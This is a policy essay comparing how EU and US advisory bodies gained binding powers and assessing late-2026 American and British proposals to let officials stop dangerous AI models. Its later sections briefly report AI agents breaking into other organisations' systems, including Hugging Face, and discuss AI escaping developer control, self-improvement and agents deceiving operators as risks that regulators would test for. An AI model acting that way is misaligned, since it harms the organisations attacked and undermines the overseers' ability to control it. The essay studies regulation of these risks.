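The judges upheld ESMA's power in January 2014. They relied on the many restrictions on it, according to a press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA may act only against a threat that crosses borders, and only if national regulators have done nothing or too little. It must consult the EU's board on systemic financial risk, notify national regulators and review its measures at least every three months. Courts can also review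 what it does. The article *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the judgment disappointing because it was brief and did not fully answer the legal adviser's arguments.

ESMA has used its powers sparingly. In 2018 it temporarily banned companies from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices. When markets fell in March 2020, it used Article 28 to lower the threshold for reporting short positions, but left bans on short selling to national regulators.

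The crisis may be only part of the explanation for ESMA. Maggetti and Vagionaki (2022), in *How to tame the beast*, argue that EU institutions also wanted to regain control of CESR, which had become more independent than they intended. An EU agency is more closely tied to the Commission than a network of regulators is. The paper compares CESR with the European Competition Network, which brings together the national authorities that enforce competition law. The two networks started within two years of each other and with similarly formal structures, but the competition network neither exceeded its mandate nor became an agency.

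That comparison rests on documents and nine interviews, and part of it has a simpler explanation. The Commission already enforced competition law itself, so a new competition agency would have been its rival. Still, the argument is a useful warning that a body can gain legal power and lose independence in the same reform.

### Data protection without a comparable disaster

Article 29 of the EU's 1995 data-protection directive set up the Article 29 Working Party, whose members included the national data-protection authorities. *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)* (2020), a page by the French authority, CNIL, describes the group as an "informal platform" where the authorities exchanged views. Its opinions were not binding. The Commission only had to report publicly on how it had responded to them, according to EPIC's *Article 29 Working Party*.

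The working party depended on its members to enforce its conclusions. In 2012 CNIL led the working party's investigation of Google's new privacy policy, and the authorities jointly asked for changes. When Google did not satisfy them, several authorities had to bring separate cases under their own laws. CNIL fined Google €150,000 in January 2014, a trivial sum for the company.

On 25 May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the working party with the European Data Protection Board. Bird & Bird's *European Data Protection Board*, a law firm's guide, notes that the membership stayed much the same, but that the board has legal personality and can settle disputes between national authorities. In a typical case involving several countries, it gains the last word as follows:

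1. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base investigates and drafts a decision.
2. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the board.
4. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses the first deadline.
5. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

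In 2023, for example, Ireland's data protection authority proposed to stop Meta transferring Europeans' Facebook data to the United States but did not propose a fine. Other national authorities objected, the board told the Irish authority to impose one, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion. The board does not fine companies, but a national authority that disagrees with it can no longer treat its view as advice.

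The Meta case began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, in June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had just revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. The scandal over his disclosures could be enough to count the board as a reactive body.

The timing counts against classifying the board that way. The Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, 17 months before the disclosures, and the proposal already included a board to replace the working party. But that board could only have given opinions, and the Commission would have held the power to intervene. The European Parliament voted in March 2014 to let the board make binding decisions, and national governments supported a similar power in 2015.

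Snowden's disclosures could therefore have influenced the power that matters most here. The political scientist Agustín Rossi has argued that they saved the regulation, which companies had been lobbying hard to weaken. They probably did help it pass in a strong form. They explain less convincingly why the board got the last word, because data-protection authorities had their own reason to object to the Commission's version, which would have let a political institution interfere with independent regulators. The regulation also does little about the spying Snowden exposed, because it does not cover national security.

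The EU was already rewriting its data-protection law, so reformers did not need a separate bill to strengthen the working party. The new board could also build on the working party's advisory work. At its first meeting, it endorsed 16 sets of guidelines that the working party had prepared on the regulation.

### How research grants gave advice practical force

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, after scientists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. The committee helped write safety guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment with precautions, such as sealed laboratories or microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

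Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, chose guidelines over regulations. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says scientists found guidelines more acceptable, and followed them partly because they feared losing NIH money. A government agency can attach conditions to its grants without a law regulating the whole field, because nobody has to accept a grant. The committee still only advised the NIH, which made the guidelines binding through its grants.

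The guidelines first applied only to research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). According to an archived NIH page, the conditions also covered whole institutions, so a university scientist with a private grant usually had to follow them too.

The NIH applied this penalty to Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles. It withdrew some of his research funding after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980.

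A company that took no federal money could lawfully ignore the guidelines. In the late 1970s Congress considered bills to extend them to industry but passed none. Many companies complied voluntarily, and some cities and states made their own rules. In 1986 the White House announced that existing regulators, including the FDA, would oversee commercial biotechnology under laws already in force. Guidelines that bind only recipients of research grants would also leave out most frontier AI developers, which get their money from investors and customers.

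The committee lost influence over gene therapy too. It had reviewed experiments on patients one by one, but researchers also needed permission from the FDA, whose authority covered privately funded trials. In July 1996 the NIH announced that it intended to abolish the committee. After receiving 71 written comments, the NIH published a revised plan that November (NIH 1997). The committee survived but stopped approving individual experiments.

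In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Officials then discovered that researchers using the same kind of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the NIH, although its guidelines required them to report every one. The FDA, unlike the NIH committee, had statutory power to stop the research, and it suspended the university's gene-therapy trials. The NIH tightened its reporting rules but did not restore the committee's power to approve experiments, and in 2019 it ended the committee's reviews of individual trials.

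### What the converted bodies had in common

| Body | Who already had power over companies or researchers | Common standards | Legal vehicle for change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESR | Its members, as national regulators | Guidelines for securities regulators | A new regulation under the EU's single-market powers | Binding powers from 2011 |
| Article 29 Working Party | Its members, as national authorities | Opinions on data-protection law | The data-protection regulation already under negotiation | Binding decisions from 2018 |
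| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | The NIH, through its grants | Laboratory safety guidelines | The terms of federal grants | Practical force from 1976, later reduced |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Nobody on its expert staff | None | None | Closed in 1995 |
| European Competition Network | Its members and the Commission | Shared enforcement practices | EU competition law | Remains a network |

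CESR and the working party consisted of people who already enforced the law. Giving these groups binding powers mostly changed how regulators settled their differences, and many companies already had to obey one of those regulators. Congress would have had to create any OTA power over companies from scratch, and OTA's experts had written no rules for it to enforce.

Their records also made the conversions faster. The de Larosière Group finished its report within four months of its appointment, partly because it could start from existing committees. Those committees, CESR, CEBS and CEIOPS, jointly supported its plan, although the Czech National Bank dissented. Legislators still needed a reason to act, but they did not have to design a new institution during a crisis.

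The gene-splicing committee fits this description less well. Its members were scientists and laypeople with no enforcement powers of their own, but its guidelines had force from the day the NIH issued them because the NIH funded research.

The competition network had every feature in the table that CESR had but did not become an agency, so these features are not enough. They may not be necessary either. The three successful bodies were chosen because they gained binding powers, and nobody has counted the comparable bodies that did not, so the success rate is unknown. Two of the three also belong to the EU, where the Commission can keep proposing stronger powers for years, so they provide little independent evidence about what Congress or the British Parliament would do.

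### A first step or a substitute

Scholars of the EU disagree about whether weak networks of regulators are a step towards stronger agencies or a lasting alternative to them. Some think EU institutions accept a weak network because they expect governments to agree to something stronger later. Boeger and Corkin reply, in *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe’s Networked Modes of Governance*, that the networks' members can influence what happens next because politicians rely on their expertise. Members who prefer a loose network may use that influence to delay or weaken an agency.

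Boeger and Corkin give the example of telecoms, where the Commission proposed a European authority in 2007 but negotiations produced a more modest body, BEREC, in which national regulators kept control. An older, more informal network of the same regulators survived alongside it. Members don't always resist such changes, since securities regulators supported ESMA. But someone who wants an advisory body to become a regulator should ask whether its members would gain or lose from the change.

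Critics argue more broadly, and plausibly, that an advisory body delays regulation by appearing to be enough. In the earlier example of a legislator with three choices, the option of an institute made licensing harder to get. Fredrickson offered guidelines as an alternative to legislation, and Congress never passed a law on gene splicing. The European Parliament asked for more integrated financial supervision from 2000 onward, but governments kept CESR advisory for almost ten years.

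Proving the charge, though, requires showing that a stronger body could have been created instead. European governments were unwilling to give CESR binding powers in 2001, so they would probably not have accepted a European regulator if CESR had never existed. National regulators would have had less practice working together. Without the NIH guidelines, Congress might have passed one of the several gene-splicing bills before it. But the experiments turned out less dangerous than many scientists had feared, so the lack of a law probably did little harm. The delay would have done much more harm if those fears had been right.

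The February 2001 report that proposed CESR suggested that governments might consider a single European regulator if a review in 2004 found that the approach had no prospect of success. But an advisory committee can look successful until something tests it, and later reviews found the system broadly satisfactory. Governments did not reconsider CESR's lack of power until the crisis exposed it.

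## Ways to write binding AI powers into law before a disaster

European governments gave CESR's successor binding powers only after a financial crisis. By late 2026, American and British politicians were considering binding powers over AI developers after incidents that had caused alarm but not mass deaths. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, and in November somebody attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI.

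### Whether it was still before the disaster

Two American proposals define a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed by early November reached neither threshold, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that after the attack on the British department, officials had no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, and benefit payments continued. Under the proposals' definition, a regulator created in early 2027 would still count as one created before a disaster.

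The incidents did, however, have some of the political effects of a disaster. By the end of July, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's legislation also became stronger. Their June draft would have had the federal testing centre write voluntary guidelines, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions no power to stop a model. The version they introduced on 23 July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two versions, but the sponsors may already have been drafting the new power.

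When Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In late September, Narayan (2026) told MPs only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, days after the attack on the department, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and promised to seek international safeguards.

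The attack only partly explains his change of mind. He had also just received a letter from AISI, and he read from it aloud to the MPs. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, AISI warned in the letter that companies are using AI to build their next models and that nobody knows how far this will go.

Burnham's safeguards do not bind anyone yet. He wants developers to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, accept independent checks and build AI for the public's benefit. He hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree to these principles in Manchester in November 2027. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

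Lau and colleagues report that the November US elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees, much as earlier legislators guarded their authority against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

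The legislator with three choices in the earlier example picked licensing over an institute once about 48% of voters were paying attention. If incidents doubled the risk voters perceive, from 10% to 20%, she would pick licensing once about 24% of voters were paying attention. Incidents short of a catastrophe could therefore make binding powers possible, at least while people remember the incidents.

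### What the proposals would do

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), by reviewing it before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |
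| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Introduced in July, and now under revision |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Undecided | Principles without legislative text |
| *Guardrails for growth* | A new British regulator | Recommendations from a committee of MPs |

The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. On 19 November Trahan released only a summary of her changes to the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text is therefore still the only complete version.

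The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence, but its deadline resembles one in the 1938 drug law. Under that law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it. Under the AI bill, the NSA would get at most one 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The deadline would stop the agency from delaying developers by doing nothing, but it would also let a developer release a dangerous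 model if reviewers ran out of time.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. According to Baker Botts, the draft is based on a framework that would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

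Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published an AI safety framework on 7 October. It would have NIST write safety standards and require developers to show through independent audits that they meet them before release. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill on voluntary testing standards. A committee aide said that penalties would be decided in later negotiations (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

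The British committee's inquiry opened in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Developers then told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL's summary, the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session. The new regulator could pause training, prohibit releases, require independent checks on safety claims and suspend services already in use.

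### One serious test result under each proposal

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a model on 22 March. On 1 March its testers find that, despite its safeguards, the model sometimes gives untrained people useful help towards making a biological weapon. Its managers think a small fix will be enough and want to keep the release date. An outside evaluator sees the result the same day and disagrees. Under current law the managers could go ahead, because federal testing is voluntary.

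| Proposal | Who learns of the result | Who can act | How fast | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, which receives the model and its test results | The NSA | By 31 March, or 30 April with an extension, if the review starts on 1 March | Enough to justify recommending a repair |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator, then the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | A federal judge in Washington | When the department has made its case | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
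| FRONTIER Act | The evaluator, then the commerce secretary within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | The commerce secretary | As soon as the developer receives an order | A preliminary judgement that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Cantwell's framework | Government testers and independent auditors | Undecided | Before release | Failure to meet a federal standard |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Independent evaluators and the regulator | The regulator | During development or before release | A risk above limits that ministers have set |

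The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed timetable. The evaluator would have to alert the secretary by 4 March, and the secretary could issue a provisional order on 5 March. He would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing it, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing by 15 March, and the secretary would have to decide by 14 April. The provisional order would lapse by 19 April unless he replaced it with a final one. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and he could renew it with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

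All this depends on the evaluator deciding that the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending" but does not say how probable the catastrophe must be. Suppose the evaluator thinks the release would add a 1% chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people within a year. One lawyer could argue that this risk is already present, and another that no attack is impending.

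If the evaluator decided that the risk was serious but not imminent, it would recommend repairs. The developer would have until 15 March to say how it would respond, and the evaluator until 22 March to give its opinion. The developer could release the model that day whatever the opinion was, because the bill does not expressly require the repairs, though officials might be able to require them by regulation. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because it would let a judge halt the model only for a near-term risk above the draft's thresholds.

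The American AI Security Act would work better in this case, because the NSA would not have to predict a catastrophe before recommending a repair. But the Act's reviews happen before a model's release, so they might miss a danger from a model that a company was still testing or using internally. The FRONTIER Act and the British proposals also cover development, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

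A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not easily pause its training in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the firms developing the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

### Access before the power to stop

Legislators unwilling to let officials stop models could start by requiring developers to share information. S. 2938, a bill pending in the US Senate since 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they met certain requirements, including giving the Energy Department details of the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

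Requiring companies to give officials access would help address uncertainty, because officials could learn about a danger sooner. It would also give a testing institute the legal rights it lacks when ministers create it without a statute. Companies have less reason to fight a reporting duty than a licensing requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours whenever they reasonably believed they had lost control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. California's law is narrower and often requires a report only if harm has actually occurred.

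However, a reporting duty may lead managers to run fewer tests or write less down, because officials will see every bad result. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring specific tests as well as disclosure, as both Cantwell and the MPs propose.

Officials also need people who can understand what they receive. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, said outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. The government is short of testers too. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, ten times its current funding.

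### Powers that a trigger brings into force

A trigger clause brings a power into force when a stated event occurs or a measurement reaches a stated level. For example, Congress could now pass a licensing law that takes effect only after an AI system escapes its developer's control and causes a specified amount of damage.

Making licensing conditional on a trigger can weaken industry's opposition, because companies that think the trigger is unlikely have less reason to fight it. In the earlier example, their opposition lowered the legislator's score for licensing by 30 points. If they saw a one-in-five chance that the trigger would operate, it might lower the score by only 6. Conditional licensing would then score 2 and an institute 1, so she would prefer conditional licensing even if only 10% of voters were paying attention. But if the trigger would come too late for half the danger, conditional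 licensing would score −2 and lose its advantage.

Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to restrict a bank more severely as its capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. At the lowest level, they normally have to close the bank or take it over within 90 days. These triggers make it harder for regulators to tolerate a failing bank, but reported capital often falls only after the bank is already in trouble. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that every bank that had failed since 2008 after coming under these rules for lack of capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money.

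An AI trigger could be late for the same reason. AISI warned in its letter that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A trigger based on deaths would protect people only from disasters after the first.

A more sensitive trigger would produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The test would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Stopping every flagged model would be expensive, and legislators would soon come under pressure to abolish the test.

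False alarms do much less harm if the trigger only starts a closer examination. The MPs want any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to lead to a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment after a serious incident. These triggers, like an alert from the EU's scientific panel, would make officials re-examine a model without committing them to a particular outcome.

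Thresholds based on computing power are triggers too, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would spare small developers as training became cheaper. But if a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to include it.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It makes a bad early rule less likely to last and reassures legislators who fear they will never get a power back from an agency.

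The effect of a sunset clause depends on which provision expires. The June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, after which states would have regained their powers over developers unless Congress renewed the block, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text had no such time limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thought even a three-year block was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

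A regulator's powers can expire even when legislators vote overwhelmingly to extend them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that regulated security at more than 3,000 chemical facilities. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired that week.

A body set up before a disaster would be especially vulnerable if its powers had to be renewed. If it did its job well, legislators might conclude after five years without a disaster that the danger had been exaggerated. Companies could lobby again at every renewal, and good testers might not want to join an agency that could soon close.

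The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this by limiting how long each emergency order lasts without setting an expiry date on the power to issue them. The secretary would have to justify a continued suspension every 90 days, but he could still act in the next emergency without asking Congress to renew his authority. If legislators want a sunset on the whole law, they could reduce the danger by letting reporting duties continue after the power to stop models expires.

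### Orders from courts and from officials

A US federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, while a factory inspector normally has to ask a federal court to intervene if the employer won't fix the problem. Congress first gave mine inspectors this power in 1952, after an explosion in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners in December 1951.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. This addresses a reasonable fear that officials might punish a company for political reasons, and it could make legislators more willing to grant the power. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the requirement need not cause a long delay. Proof would be a bigger problem than speed, because the government would have to gather evidence about a harm that had not yet happened and explain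 it to a judge with no training in AI.

The FRONTIER Act would instead let the secretary act first. Courts could normally review only a final order, so a company might wait up to 45 days to challenge a mistake. That is a long time when new frontier models appear every few weeks, but mistakenly allowing a release could be much worse than mistakenly delaying one, especially if the developer published the model's weights. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model for a week or two and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

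Both bills would also prevent other federal agencies from halting a model because of such risks. The FRONTIER Act would apply this rule even to the president. Companies might use the rule to challenge measures like June's temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's models if officials justified those measures by citing an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would then need to persuade only the Commerce Department to avoid an emergency stop. The department may be reluctant to halt a successful American product because it promotes American exports and the president can fire its secretary.

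### Separate testers and regulators

The MPs want to keep AISI separate from the new regulator. As with OTA, the hope is that experts without power will stay neutral and keep companies' cooperation, but here the regulator could act on their advice.

Separating AISI from the regulator would protect candour less than a similar separation did in aviation, where NASA could remove pilots' names before sharing their reports. AISI could not hide which model had failed a test, because the regulator would need to know which one to stop. Companies might therefore treat a visit from AISI as the start of an enforcement case. The regulator would also need its own experts to judge AISI's evidence, so the two bodies would compete for the same few experts.

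The American bills would give much of the testing to private evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them if the payment did not affect their independence, and the FRONTIER Act would have developers hire them. The evaluators would therefore have a reason to be lenient, like the pollution auditors whom factories hired in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would also give them a reason to be strict, because officials would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That could lead evaluators to issue unnecessary warnings, and nobody knows which pressure would be stronger.

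The American AI Security Act would have the NSA both test models and recommend changes that developers would generally have to make. This would avoid a handover between agencies, but the NSA has its own conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so a model that is good at finding them could be useful to it.

Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Officials with security clearances would test a model's ability to help design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could study whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would make better use of scarce staff, but someone would still have to combine the results, because an agent that can escape is more dangerous if it can also help build a weapon.
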